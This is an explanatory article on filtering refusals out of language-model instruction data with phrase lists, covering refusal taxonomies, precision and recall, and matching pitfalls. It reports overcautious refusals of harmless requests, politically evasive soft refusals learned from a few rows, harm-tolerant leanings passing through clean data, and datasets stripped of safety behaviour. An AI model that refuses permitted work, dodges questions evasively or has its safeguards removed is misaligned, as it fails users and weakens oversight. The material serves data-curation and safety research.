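# Filtering refusals out of language-model training data with phrase lists, and the errors this makes

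## Refusals in instruction data and the errors a filter can make

Instruction data is the set of examples that developers use to turn a language model into an assistant. A model trained only on web pages and books continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers teach it to do so by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on pairs of requests and answers. Each pair, or each whole conversation, is one row of the dataset, and every row makes the model a little more likely to give that sort of answer to that sort of request. Fine-tuning treats every answer as correct, so a row that answers a request for a poem with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" trains the model to refuse such requests.

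A refusal is an answer that declines all or part of a request. Developers often delete rows with refusals before fine-tuning, and the simplest way to find them is to search the answers for a phrase list, a set of stock wordings such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The search needs no second model and almost no computing, but it flags some useful answers that contain the stock wording and misses some refusals that don't.

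### Where the refusals come from

People wrote the answers in some instruction datasets, but that gets expensive at the sizes developers now use. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chipmaker Nvidia's report on one of its open models, reports more than 18 million training samples in total. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, lists about 2.3 million rows for the fine-tuning of its smaller reasoning model. So developers collect requests, often from logs of real chatbot use, and have an existing model, called the source model, write the answers. Nvidia used one OpenAI model and two from Alibaba's Qwen family for its general chat data, and the Olmo developers used DeepSeek R1 for their chat and safety answers.

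Training data generated by a model contains whatever that model tends to write, including refusals. When Nvidia used a Qwen model to translate English training data into five other languages, the model wrote in some rows that it could not translate the text. Nvidia excluded those rows.

*R1dacted* (2025), a study of how DeepSeek R1 avoids topics that are politically sensitive in China, contains a controlled test of how much harm a few such rows can do. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 rows of reasoning examples plus up to 30 rows in which R1 had dodged a question about Taiwan. With 30 added rows, the model dodged 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, or 95.5%. Its scores on three mathematics and science tests moved by only a few points, some up and some down, so a developer who looked only at those scores would not have noticed the change.

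Those 30 rows were soft refusals, which avoided the question with a stock passage favourable to China and contained no statement of refusal. The researchers also tried replacing the final answer with one fixed sentence of apology. Ten rows of that kind produced a 98.5% rate of non-answers, against 82% for ten of the original rows. The researchers suspect that a fixed sentence is easier to memorise. A phrase list could easily catch the fixed apology, but it would miss the soft refusals, which the model learned nearly as well.

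The rows added in the test were all on the same subject as the test questions. DeepSeek's own smaller models, which the company trained on roughly 800,000 samples from R1, behaved very differently, avoiding only between 0.15% and 0.30% of 10,030 questions that R1 had avoided. The researchers think a few non-answers probably got into DeepSeek's training data, but they did not confirm this.

Models trained on refusals can also refuse harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones in the data. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary rows plus 256 rows that refused harmful requests. One of these models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. It answered only 39% and 41% of the questions in two sets of harmless questions containing alarming words. When the researchers removed the opening apology from the 256 rows but kept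 the explanation of the danger, those figures rose to 71% and 60%, which suggests that the stock apology caused much of the problem. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) had already found that safety examples in instruction data reduce harmful replies but can make models overly cautious.

Deleting refusals does not remove everything a source model passes on. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of a model to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another copy to avoid it. Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals, so a refusal filter would have had nothing to remove. Small student models trained on the two sets of answers still diverged when they had to choose between a business objective and human safety. In one pair, the student of the cautious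 copy avoided harm in 59% of scenarios, and the student of the other copy did so in 31%. The effect was weaker with a second family of source models. The students did not differ consistently on two standard tests of refusal, so the finding bears more on a model's leanings than on its refusals.

### What counts as a refusal

Three invented answers show the difficulty.

- A user wants to get into a neighbour's locked shed. The answer: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with opening a lock that isn't yours."
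- A user asks for a caption for an attached photo. The answer: "I'm sorry, but I cannot see images. If you describe the photo, I can suggest a caption."
- A user asks how long to boil an egg. The answer: "As an AI I can't taste the result, but six minutes in boiling water gives a soft yolk and eleven a firm one."

The first is a safety refusal, and the second is a refusal from inability. The third is a complete answer with a disclaimer, which is a statement about being an AI or having limits. A filter whose phrase list includes "I'm sorry" and "As an AI" would delete all three.

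Researchers who label refusals by hand mostly judge an answer by how much of the request it fulfills. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort answers into full, partial and no compliance. They ignore whether the model says it will comply, because models sometimes say they refuse and then do the task, or say they will do it and then don't. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, similarly counts a response that commits to an answer as an attempted answer, even if it also contains refusal language. The egg answer is not a refusal under either rule.

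Answers that only partly comply are harder to classify. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) count an answer as a refusal if it declines the instruction "partially or completely", whereas Li and colleagues put partial compliance in a separate class. Von Recum and colleagues exclude answers that fail the user without openly declining, which they regard as a malfunction, so the evasive answers about Taiwan would fall outside their definition.

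The paper's main contribution is a scheme of 16 refusal categories, built from earlier work and from refusals in public training data. The scheme has two branches. In a "should not" refusal, the model could produce the answer but declines because of a rule or a risk. In a "cannot" refusal, the model lacks an ability, a fact, or part of the request. The table lists the main categories, with example requests adapted from the paper.

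| Branch | Category | Ground for declining | Example request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should not | Legal compliance | Helping would be illegal | Tips for getting away with shoplifting |
| Should not | Privacy | The answer would expose someone's personal details | A mayor's private mobile number |
| Should not | Information hazards | The knowledge itself could cause harm | How to create a dangerous virus |
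| Should not | Not safe for work | The content is explicit or offensive | A sex scene on a train |
| Cannot | Missing context | The user left out something necessary | The nearest restaurant, with no location |
| Cannot | Modalities | The model lacks the input or output channel | A drawing of a cat |
| Cannot | Skill level | The task exceeds the model's ability | 987,654 times 123,456 |
| Cannot | Knowledge cutoff | The event came after the training data ended | The winner of a recent World Series |

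Most older lists of refusal types covered only the first branch because their makers cared about safety, but a developer cleaning instruction data meets both. Some entries in the second branch are barely failures. In the restaurant example, a sensible assistant would ask for the user's location. Another "cannot" category, invalid premise, includes answers that correct a mistake in the question.

One answer can belong to several categories because a model can have more than one reason to decline. Von Recum and colleagues give the example of a request for a graphic image, which a text model has to refuse both because of the content and because it cannot draw. Overlap also occurs within a branch: a text model asked for a video of the first 10^30 digits of pi lacks both the skill and the output channel. The researchers concluded that for any set of categories, someone could nearly always construct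 a refusal that fits them all, and they gave up on making theirs mutually exclusive.

In the main set of 8,650 refusals, 72.4% have one label, 25.5% have two, and about 2% have more. The true share with more than one label is probably larger, because GPT-4o proposed a label for each row before a person checked it, and annotators got credit for finishing rows, not for adding labels.

Short refusals are ambiguous in a different way. In the paper's examples, "Sorry, I can't help with that" answers requests for song lyrics, an explicit story and a dangerous virus. Only the request distinguishes these refusals, and a phrase list normally checks only the answer. Even people who see both the request and the answer disagree. Four annotators independently labelled 501 refusals. All four chose the same single category for 27% of them, and for about 10% they used four or more categories between them.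 The researchers had picked those refusals for variety, so ordinary data should be easier to label. Li and colleagues used only four possible reasons (capacity, policy, ethics or none given), and their two annotators agreed perfectly on a sample of 100 answers. However, all of their requests were harmful, which leaves out most of the "cannot" branch.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 rows, 100 of them refusals, and the developer wants to remove every refusal. The base rate, or the share of refusals before filtering, is 10%. A phrase list flags 120 rows for removal. Someone then reads all 1,000 answers and sorts them as follows.

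| | Filter removes the row | Filter keeps the row |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is a refusal | 90 (correct) | 10 (false negatives) |
| The answer is not a refusal | 30 (false positives) | 870 (correct) |

A false positive is a row that the filter removes although it is not the kind of answer the developer meant to remove, like the one about the egg. A false negative is an unwanted answer that the filter keeps. Two ratios summarise the table:

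precision = refusals removed ÷ all rows removed = 90 ÷ 120 = 75%

recall = refusals removed ÷ all refusals in the data = 90 ÷ 100 = 90%

Precision falls when the filter discards useful answers, and recall falls when it keeps refusals. Adding a phrase to the list can raise recall and never lowers it, but usually lowers precision. The share of rows handled correctly, 96% here, is a poor measure of the filter because one that removed nothing would score 90%.

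Precision also depends on the base rate, which is a property of the data and not of the list. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the share of non-refusals that the filter wrongly removes (30 out of 900, or one in thirty) and *b* for the base rate. Then

precision = *r* × *b* ÷ (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

If the same list is run over 1,000 rows with only 10 refusals, a base rate of 1%, it removes 9 refusals and 33 useful answers, and precision drops to 21%. On a test set where half the answers are refusals, the same list would have a precision of about 96%. A precision figure from a test of refusal behaviour, where refusals are plentiful by design, is therefore a poor guide to precision on a dataset where they are rare. In practice, *f* also varies between datasets, since cookery and medical questions attract different disclaimers.

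All of these counts depend on what the developer wants to remove. If the developer wants to remove only safety refusals, the answer about the photo becomes a false positive, although it is a real refusal.

A filter's false positive is easy to confuse with a false refusal, which occurs when a trained model turns down a harmless request, as in Kim and Kim's balloon example. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measures false refusals as the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that a finished model refuses, directly or indirectly. If a source model refuses the balloon question and the refusal ends up in the instruction data, a filter that deletes the row has made no error. A false positive would be deleting a good set of balloon instructions because they open with "I'm sorry to hear the party is tomorrow". The reported metrics can also cause confusion. Kim and Kim report a precision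 of 0.94 and a recall of 0.40 for the balloon model, but they treat compliance as the positive class, so the recall means that the model answered 40% of the harmless questions and doesn't measure how well refusals were detected.

Developers filter the source model's answers after collecting them and before fine-tuning on them. *Olmo 3* sets out a typical order: gather the requests, generate the answers, filter, choose the proportions of the mixture, remove anything that overlaps with the test sets, and train. The same filtering pass usually removes other traces of the source model, such as the "identity leaks" that *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists among its deletions. At this stage, developers can easily undo a wrong deletion if they kept the original rows. After fine-tuning, they can no longer remove a missed refusal's effect on the model by deleting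 its row.

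## Deciding which refusals to remove

One developer may delete refusals in order to discard requests that the source model couldn't handle, while another may delete them to get a model with no safety training. Both could search for the word "sorry" and flag the same rows, but disagree about which rows should have been kept.

### Discarding failed generations

Some developers treat a refusal as a sign that the request is broken. *WizardLM* (2023) describes a method for making instruction data harder. The researchers started with the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, an earlier public dataset. They had ChatGPT rewrite each one into a more complex instruction or a rarer one from the same field, then answer the new instruction. They did this for four rounds.

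Rewriting sometimes produces an instruction that the model can't sensibly answer, so the researchers rejected any rewrite that showed one of four signs of failure. One was an answer of fewer than 80 words that contained "sorry", which they found often meant that the model was struggling with the instruction. The others were a rewrite that added nothing to the original, an answer consisting only of punctuation and very common words, and an instruction that copied words from the rewriting prompt, such as "rewritten prompt".

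After a rejection, the original instruction went back into the pool for another attempt in the next round, so a wrong rejection lost one rewrite but didn't remove the subject from the data. Rejections also seem to have been uncommon. The originals plus four rounds of rewrites would have totaled 260,000 instructions if every rewrite had succeeded, and the final dataset had about 250,000. Going by these rounded figures, the four checks together rejected roughly 10,000 rewrites, or 5%.

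Under this aim, it doesn't matter why the model declined. It would be correct to delete both the refusal to open a neighbour's shed and the refusal to caption a photo, because neither request got a useful answer. The clearest false positives are answers that apologise because the task calls for it. If an instruction asks for a short note to a neighbour about a broken fence, a good answer may well contain "sorry" and be 40 words long.

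Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, automated the design of the rewriting prompt itself. At each step, a language model studied what had gone wrong with the current prompt and proposed several replacements. The researchers tried each candidate on a set of test instructions and kept the one with the lowest failure rate:

failure rate = answers that match a failure rule ÷ instructions in the test set

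Three rules use the wording of a model's answer to detect failed rewrites of an instruction, and none of them includes the word "sorry". An answer that begins with "Understood" or "Thank you" and ends with a question mark suggests that the rewrite is no harder than the original. One that begins with "Sure" and ends with a question mark suggests that the rewrite is too vague to answer without clarification. The phrase "please provide" suggests that the rewrite lost something the model needs, such as the text it was supposed to summarise.

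Many of these answers would fall under "missing context" in von Recum and colleagues' scheme, and a developer who wanted to teach a model when to ask for that context would keep them. Zeng and colleagues counted these answers as failures because they were judging the rewritten instruction. They also used the rules only to rank candidate prompts, so false positives had little effect on the ranking unless they were more common under one candidate than another.

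Translation is a simpler case, because a request to translate a harmless text almost never calls for a refusal. *PosIR* (2026), a multilingual test collection for search systems, used a phrase blacklist and language detection to flag translations that the model might have refused to make. This identified 2,249 refusals, including 1,378 in Arabic and 323 in Korean, and led to the removal of 2,223 documents and 26 search queries. Although this was test data rather than instruction data, the same aim applies to translated training rows. A false positive would be a faithful translation of a text in which somebody apologises or says no.

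### Replacing inherited refusals

Other developers delete the source model's refusals because they intend to supply their own. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), a project on defending models against users who try to get around their safety training, started from a general instruction dataset called Tulu2Mix. Some of the dataset's answers to harmful requests began with a refusal and then complied. The researchers argued that a model can't learn to refuse coherently from such examples.

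They therefore removed every row in which a keyword filter found a refusal, which left about 300,000. They then added 200,000 rows from WildJailbreak, a new safety dataset. Half of the added rows contained refusals of harmful requests, some direct and some disguised, and the other half contained full answers to harmless requests that looked suspicious.

Losing a good safety refusal matters little because this plan adds about 100,000 new ones. False negatives matter more, because a contradictory row that the filter misses still trains the model in the behaviour the researchers wanted to remove.

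A more careful definition of refusal can make this filter worse. *WildGuard* (2024) presents a tool for moderating conversations with language models. Under its labelling rules, an answer is a refusal if it declines all or part of the request or steers away from it, but not if it refuses and then complies, or answers fully with a warning. These rules make sense for moderation, where the question is whether the user got what they asked for. But a developer who replaced the keyword filter with a classifier trained on these rules would keep the rows that worried the WildTeaming researchers. A phrase list would flag those rows because they open with a refusal, even though they go on to comply.

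Badly formed refusals can be rewritten instead of deleted. Kim and Kim prepared their safety data with a prompt that restructured each answer to a harmful request as one refusal statement followed by at least two sentences of explanation. The prompt included an instruction to write a new refusal statement if the original answer had none.

Refusals from inability are harder to replace. WildJailbreak covers harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes, so it has little to replace a deleted row in which a model rightly said that it couldn't see a photo. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports this problem with tool use, in which a model calls outside programs such as a calendar or a weather service. About 780 of the rows the researchers sampled from Nvidia's Nemotron data contained phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...". In some of them, the refusal had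 been copied into the user's side of the conversation.

A small model trained on such rows learned to refuse more widely. After the researchers filtered them out, the trained model again called a tool on every simple request. But of 240 requests that no available tool fitted, it called a tool on 33 more than the model had before any of this training. The researchers think the filter removed correct refusals along with the needless ones. The two kinds can have identical wording and differ only in which tools were available.

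The Olmo developers deliberately generated refusals for the same kind of data. *Olmo 3* includes a prompt for generating a user request close to a tool's subject but beyond its functions, followed by an answer that declines and explains why. The developers then discarded generated conversations that didn't meet the prompt's requirements, so in this batch a conversation should be deleted if it lacks a refusal.

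### Removing moralizing and safety behaviour

In 2023, developers outside the large laboratories published "unfiltered" versions of several public instruction datasets. The name is confusing because they made these versions by deleting rows. "Unfiltered" refers to the behaviour they wanted from the trained model.

Cognitive Computations published a model trained on one such version of the WizardLM data. Its model card, the page that describes the model to users, gives the filtering rule only in general terms, as leaving out responses that "contained alignment / moralizing". The stated aim was to produce a model without built-in alignment, so that others could add alignment "of any sort" separately, for example by further training on human preferences. The card includes a warning that the model has no guardrails and that users are responsible for what they do with it.

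This resembles the WildTeaming plan in that both remove the inherited behaviour and leave room for a replacement. However, WildTeaming supplies the replacement, while the card's plan leaves users to add one if they want it. For a developer with this aim, deleting any safety refusal is correct, even if nothing replaces it.

The filter is also meant to remove some answers that aren't refusals by any definition. Suppose a user asks for the odds of drawing a flush in poker, and the answer gives them correctly but then adds a paragraph on the dangers of gambling. Deleting this row is correct because of the lecture. But if the phrase list contained a word like "moral", the filter would also wrongly delete an essay on Kant's ethics.

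People wanted these datasets for different reasons. On the discussion page of a model trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, the user winglian asked in *sharegpt dataset* for a version based on an unfiltered copy of the data, saying that the copy reduced the number of "as an AI model" responses. This complaint is about how the model talks about itself, and a developer could address it without deleting any safety refusals that don't contain the phrase.

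### Removing persona statements and rebalancing apologies

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first trained their model on all of UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5. The model tended to open its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car, and it got capital letters wrong. The researchers corrected the capitalisation in about 5% of the data and applied several filters to favour helpful answers and remove unwanted ones, which left about 200,000 conversations.

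Other filters also contributed to the drop from 1.47 million, so it can't be read as a count of persona statements. The case is still useful because the target was a disclaimer in front of a complete answer. Deleting the answer about boiling an egg is correct for this aim, though it would be a false positive for almost every other aim in this section. Even here the request matters, because "I don't have personal experiences" is the right answer when a user asks whether the model has ever been to Lisbon.

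Meta's developers chose not to delete all such rows. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that early rounds of training data had an overly apologetic tone. The developers identified overused phrases, including "I'm sorry" and "I apologize", and balanced the proportion of rows containing them. No single apology is an error on this view. The error lies in their share of the data, so the developer has to choose a target share and work out how many rows to keep:

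flagged rows to keep = *t* × *n* ÷ (1 − *t*)

where *t* is the target share and *n* is the number of rows without the phrase. With invented figures of 900 ordinary rows, 100 apologetic ones and a target of 2%, the developer keeps 18 of the 100. The formula doesn't determine which 18. Keeping those in which an apology suits the request would take a second filter or a person.

A low overall share of refusals can also hide a cluster on one subject. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, refused a range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13. When the researchers searched its training data for the phone's name, they found several rows in which the assistant refused to give technical details of it. They concluded that the model had learned to reject the phrase "iPhone 13" instead of learning to protect confidential information. The phone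 had been on sale for about two years by December 2023, when the training data of the underlying Llama model ended.

A keyword search shows only that the refusals and the behaviour occur together. Retraining without the rows would give stronger evidence. The explanation is still plausible, because a small Qwen model learned to dodge questions about Taiwan from just 30 rows. A developer worried about this would count refusals by topic as well as in total, and might delete refusals that look reasonable individually.

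### What recent open models' developers filter

The open training reports of 2025 and 2026 mostly describe filters for things other than refusals. *Olmo 3* lists six kinds of filtering for its reasoning data, and none targets refusals as such. The closest one searches for statements about knowledge cutoff dates and for signs that the text came from or was addressed to a particular model. The developers wanted to keep the model from making false claims about itself, which is similar to the aim of the Zephyr filter.

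The Olmo developers kept nearly all of three datasets that teach a model when to decline and when not to. After filtering, 10,227 of 10,460 rows remained in CoCoNot, 38,315 of 38,794 in the WildGuard data, and 41,100 of 41,420 in WildJailbreak. They cut far more from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. One step removed 48% of the 74,997 rows in its newer portion by using existing labels to drop rows with an unsafe request or answer. Dropping rows with unsafe requests removes both compliant answers and refusals, so the combined effect resembles the WildTeaming plan without a phrase list.

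Nvidia still matches phrases, but to remove political bias. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that some source models produced reasoning and answers that sided with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives, so the developers removed every row that matched patterns such as "our nation/party" or "our values". This kind of filter might catch some of the evasive answers about Taiwan, but it might also delete a company's draft mission statement that mentions "our values".

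According to Nvidia's next report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the developers generated safety answers under an explicit response policy and tried to keep needless references to the policy out of the final text. They then removed answers that a classifier flagged as unsafe. Unlike a refusal filter, this step deletes harmful compliance and would normally keep a polite refusal.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes rules against endless repetition, harmful content and personal information, followed by a model-based check for unnatural mixing of languages. After these filters and the removal of test questions, 871,000 rows remained. In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) relied more on an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade answers. For much of their newly generated data, the judge usually considered coherence,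 relevance, complexity, style and tone. A failed answer went back for another attempt, and the developers discarded the row if it still failed after a set number of tries. None of these criteria is specific to refusals, though a needless refusal could fail on relevance. The developers also kept a significant part of their previous model's dataset, so any refusals left in that part could carry over.

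### One answer under two aims

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain with caustic soda, and the source model writes:

"I'm sorry, but I can't give instructions for handling dangerous chemicals. Wear gloves and goggles, stir the soda into cold water a little at a time, pour the mixture slowly down the drain, and rinse with plenty of water after half an hour."

The answer contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, so the WizardLM rule would reject the row. This is a false positive for a developer who wants to discard requests that the model couldn't handle, because the model handled this one. But the deletion is correct for a developer who wants to remove contradictory refusals before adding new safety data, because training on the row teaches a model to announce a refusal and then comply. The labelling rules in *WildGuard* would not class the answer as a refusal, so the deletion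 would count as an error for both developers if precision were measured against those labels.

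## Writing the phrase list and matching it

Once a developer has decided which answers to remove, the filter itself is a short program. In outline:

```
normalize every entry in the phrase list

for each conversation:
    for each answer in it:
        text = normalize(answer)
        part = the part of text to search
        if part contains an entry and no exception applies:
            flag the answer
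    if the conversation has a flagged answer:
        remove that exchange, or the whole conversation
```

A row with one request and one answer counts as a conversation with a single exchange. The program searches only the model's answers, because users also write "sorry" and "I can't".

Published programs differ at nearly every step. Researchers wrote them to score models' answers to test requests, usually to measure how often a model refuses. The same code can filter training data, but a phrase that works well on a test full of refusals can work badly on training data.

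### Normalizing the text

A computer treats "I'm sorry" and "i'm sorry" as different strings. Normalizing removes such differences before the search, usually starting with capital letters. The program has to convert both the answers and the phrase list to lower case. For example, *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of defences that stop a model from giving away a password, lists the phrase "sorry, but I can't assist with that". A program that converted only the answers would never match this phrase, because of its capital "I". The phrase works in that study because its checks ignore case.

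Apostrophes can make a filter miss refusals because models write both straight (') and curly (’) ones. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, used regular expressions, which are patterns that can match several spellings. Their pattern for "I can't" makes the straight apostrophe optional, so it also finds "I cant" but misses "I can’t" with a curly apostrophe. The patterns in the published code of avise, a package for evaluating language models, allow extra spaces between words but also contain only straight apostrophes. Both programs need a step that converts curly apostrophes to straight ones before matching.

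Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, went further and replaced every symbol with a space. Both spellings of "can't" then become "can t", and the asterisks that mark bold text disappear. The list needs the same treatment, since "i can't" no longer matches anything. Stripping the symbols from an entry that contains nothing else, such as the emoji of a person gesturing "no" in the *Gandalf* list, would leave an empty string. In most programming languages, every text counts as containing an empty string, so the filter would flag the entire dataset.

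Misspelled entries fail without warning. *THINK BEFORE REFUSAL* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists "I'm not apable", which does no harm because the correct spelling is also on the list. The printed list also has "I am sorry" twice but omits "I'm sorry", which could matter more. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses a list modelled on the one from XSTest, a test of false refusals. One of its entries is "it'm not sure that it's appropriate", which no model is likely to write. The correct contraction is missing, so the list misses a refusal that opens with it.

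A developer can find such entries by counting each entry's matches and checking any that have none. Repeated entries are also worth checking. The list in *HOW POST-TRAINING RESHAPES LLMS* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) has "I can't" three times, perhaps because the originals had different apostrophes that came out the same in print.

### Choosing which part of the answer to search

The simplest rule is substring matching, which flags an answer if it contains any phrase on the list. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), a study of how refusal works inside models, used this rule with 12 phrases, including "I cannot" and "As an AI". *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a large safety test, used the same rule with a much longer list.

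Substring matching ignores where words begin. If it also ignores case, the SALAD-Bench entry "As an" matches "the house was an old mill", and "No," matches "a piano, two violins and a cello". A regular expression can prevent both mistakes by requiring the match to start at the beginning of a word. It would still match "As an example, take the number 12", which isn't a refusal.

Prefix matching flags an answer only if it begins with a phrase on the list. Du and colleagues kept all 12 phrases from the earlier study, added five new ones and counted them only at the start of an answer. This avoids flagging a story in which a character says "I can't", but it misses a refusal that opens politely, such as "Thank you for asking. Unfortunately, I can't open that link." A space before the phrase would also prevent a match, so Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues stripped leading spaces first.

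A window is a compromise between the two. The program searches for the phrase anywhere in the first part of the answer, on the theory that a model usually declines early. Researchers have chosen quite different sizes:

- *INSEP* (2026), which tests a defence against the removal of a model's refusals, describes a matcher with 23 strings and a window of 150 characters, or about 25 English words.
- *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) uses the first 200 characters.
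- Zhong and Li use the first 500, or a little over 80 words.

These sizes suit the answers in each test. Zhong and Li stopped every answer after 150 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write), or roughly 600 characters of English, so their window covered most of each answer. Answers in instruction data can run to several thousand characters, and the same window would miss the refusal if a model wrote the first half of an essay and then declined to write the second. Rows from reasoning models often begin with the model's working, where "I can't" may refer to a step in a proof, so the window for these rows should start at the final answer.

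The position rule can also vary by phrase. In the *Gandalf* list, "i'm sorry" counts only at the start of an answer, while "is illegal and unethical" counts anywhere. An apology in the first words of an answer is much stronger evidence of refusal than one in the middle of a letter. The longer phrase is unusual enough to mean much the same thing wherever it appears.

### Choosing the phrases

The published lists share many phrases but differ in length and in how much ordinary language they match. The table compares seven of them, and its counts include repeated entries.

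| List | Entries | Where a match counts | Some of its broader entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* | 12 | Anywhere | "I cannot", "As an AI" |
| Zhong and Li | 13 patterns | First 500 characters | "decline", "not able to" |
| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues | 19 | Start | "no,", "it is not accurate" |
| Du and colleagues | 19 | Start | "I don't", "I am not" |
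| Mallari and colleagues | 19 | Anywhere, after a check for compliance | "sorry", "language model" |
| Si and colleagues | 22 | Anywhere, followed by human review | "I don't", "I do not" |
| SALAD-Bench | 50 | Anywhere | "illegal", "As an", "No," |

For filtering, what matters about an entry is how often it appears in useful answers. On that basis, entries fall into three groups.

| Group | Entries | A useful answer that would match |
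|---|---|---|
| Specific | "I can't assist", "I cannot provide" | A play in which a clerk says "I can't assist you without a ticket" |
| Ambiguous | "I'm sorry", "As an AI" | "I'm sorry for your loss. Here is a draft of the eulogy." |
| Overbroad | "I don't", "illegal", "As an" | "Insider trading is illegal because it cheats other investors." |

Specific phrases rarely occur outside refusals, but each one catches only a few refusals. Ambiguous phrases catch many more, but they need to be combined with a position rule, a length limit or an exception. Overbroad phrases are so common in ordinary writing that a match is weak evidence that the model declined.

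An overbroad entry in a phrase list makes any longer entry that contains it redundant. In SALAD-Bench's list, "As an" already matches everything that "As an AI" would match, and "illegal" covers "is illegal and unethical". With case ignored, 19 of the 50 entries could be removed without changing any results, because each one repeats another entry or contains a shorter one. The longer phrases have no effect unless the broad ones are deleted.

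Researchers had reasons to include broad phrases. If the request is for help with a burglary, an answer containing "illegal" is probably a refusal. SALAD-Bench used keyword matching to estimate how often models rejected each harmful question, then left many commonly rejected questions out of a harder set. Some wrong matches would not ruin that selection. Si and colleagues could include "I don't" because human judges read the answers after the string search, a check that is missing when a filter deletes a million rows overnight. They avoided relying on a model for this check because the model might itself refuse to judge a question that sounded harmful.

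Some entries reflect the phrasing of particular models. The list in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) includes "OpenAI", "creativity", "self-care" and "awesome coffee". The paper uses the list to look for refusals of harmless requests, and these entries probably came from answers in which a model steered the user towards something more cheerful. On a general dataset, they would flag café reviews and essays on painting.

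Even a short list fits some models better than others. The matcher in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* missed between 7% and 30.5% of refusals, depending on the model's training. Li, Dong and colleagues also warn that keyword detection needs a different list for each model. A developer should therefore start the list with refusals from the model that generated the data, then supplement it with published lists.

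*Steering the CensorShip* (2025), which studies refusal and censorship inside models, has a useful way of organizing a list. It divides its patterns into three groups:

- refusals, such as "I'm unable" and "I apologize";
- statements about policy, such as "morally wrong" and "goes against my";
- corrections of the user, such as "It is impossible" and "There is no".

The researchers counted all three groups as refusals, but a developer could switch each group on or off. Someone who wants to remove moralizing would keep the second group in the phrase list. Almost anyone cleaning instruction data should drop the third from the list, because "There is no king of Switzerland" is the best answer to a question about the Swiss king's name.

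Other studies have reused the 12-phrase list with small changes. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024), a paper on reducing false refusals, added only "I'm just an AI". After checking some results by hand, the researchers kept string matching to track general trends but used the WildGuard classifier for their main safety results.

### Exceptions for length and compliance

Many false positives come from long answers that contain an apology or a disclaimer somewhere. A length limit exempts them by flagging an answer only if it is short and contains a listed phrase. WizardLM's rule, for example, flags answers that contain "sorry" and have fewer than 80 words. Some model-based judges also consider length. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reproduces the judge's instructions for AgentHarm, a test of models that use tools. The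 judge must count an answer as a refusal if it "is short and contains a clear refusal message".

A length limit wrongly flags some complete answers that are very short, and it misses some refusals that are long because the model explains the risk, suggests alternatives and gives a helpline number. The right limit depends on the source model, so a developer should check the lengths of some known refusals from that model before choosing one.

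Exceptions can also target wording. A developer might exempt "I'm sorry to hear" and "I'm sorry for your loss", or skip the apology entries when the request contains "apology" or "letter". Each exception can let refusals through. For example, the refusal "I'm sorry to hear that, but I can't discuss medication" begins with an exempt phrase, so the program should ignore only that phrase and still search for the other phrases on the list.

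Mallari and colleagues found a more general solution while testing whether language models could predict which of 1,000 criminal defendants would offend again within two years. The models had to answer yes or no. The researchers first tried a refusal search based on XSTest's, but it produced many false positives because the models often objected at length and then answered. Mallari and colleagues call these answers soft refusals, but unlike DeepSeek R1's evasive answers about Taiwan, they do eventually give the user a prediction.

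Such answers contain signs of both refusal and compliance, so the result depends on which search comes first. The researchers put compliance first:

1. Normalize the text, and delete phrases in which "yes" or "no" is not an answer, such as "yes or no" and "there are no".
2. Search for phrases that state a prediction, such as "would be yes" or "leaning towards no". If one appears, record that prediction and stop.
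3. Search for the refusal phrases. If one appears, record a refusal and stop.
4. Otherwise, record the first "yes" or "no" in the text. If there is neither, record a refusal.

One invented answer is "As an AI, I can't predict what anyone will do, but if I had to choose, my answer would be no." Step 2 finds "would be no" and records a prediction. If step 3 ran before step 2, the program would find "as an AI" and record a refusal.

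Step 4 also reverses the usual default. An ordinary phrase list keeps any answer that contains none of its phrases, so evasive answers stay in the data. This program treats any answer without a prediction as a refusal, whatever its wording. That only works because of step 1, without which "It would be unfair to give a yes or no here" would count as a "yes".

The researchers inspected the results by hand and reported nearly perfect precision and recall, but every question in their study had the same two possible answers. The method should transfer well to training data with a fixed format, such as multiple-choice questions or sums that end in a number. The signs of compliance are weaker for open-ended requests. Numbered steps or a block of code usually mean the model did the task, but a refusal can include a numbered list of helplines. "Here's" often introduces a full answer, but the *Safeguarding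 LLMs* list includes "here's an alternative" and "here's a different" as signs of refusal.

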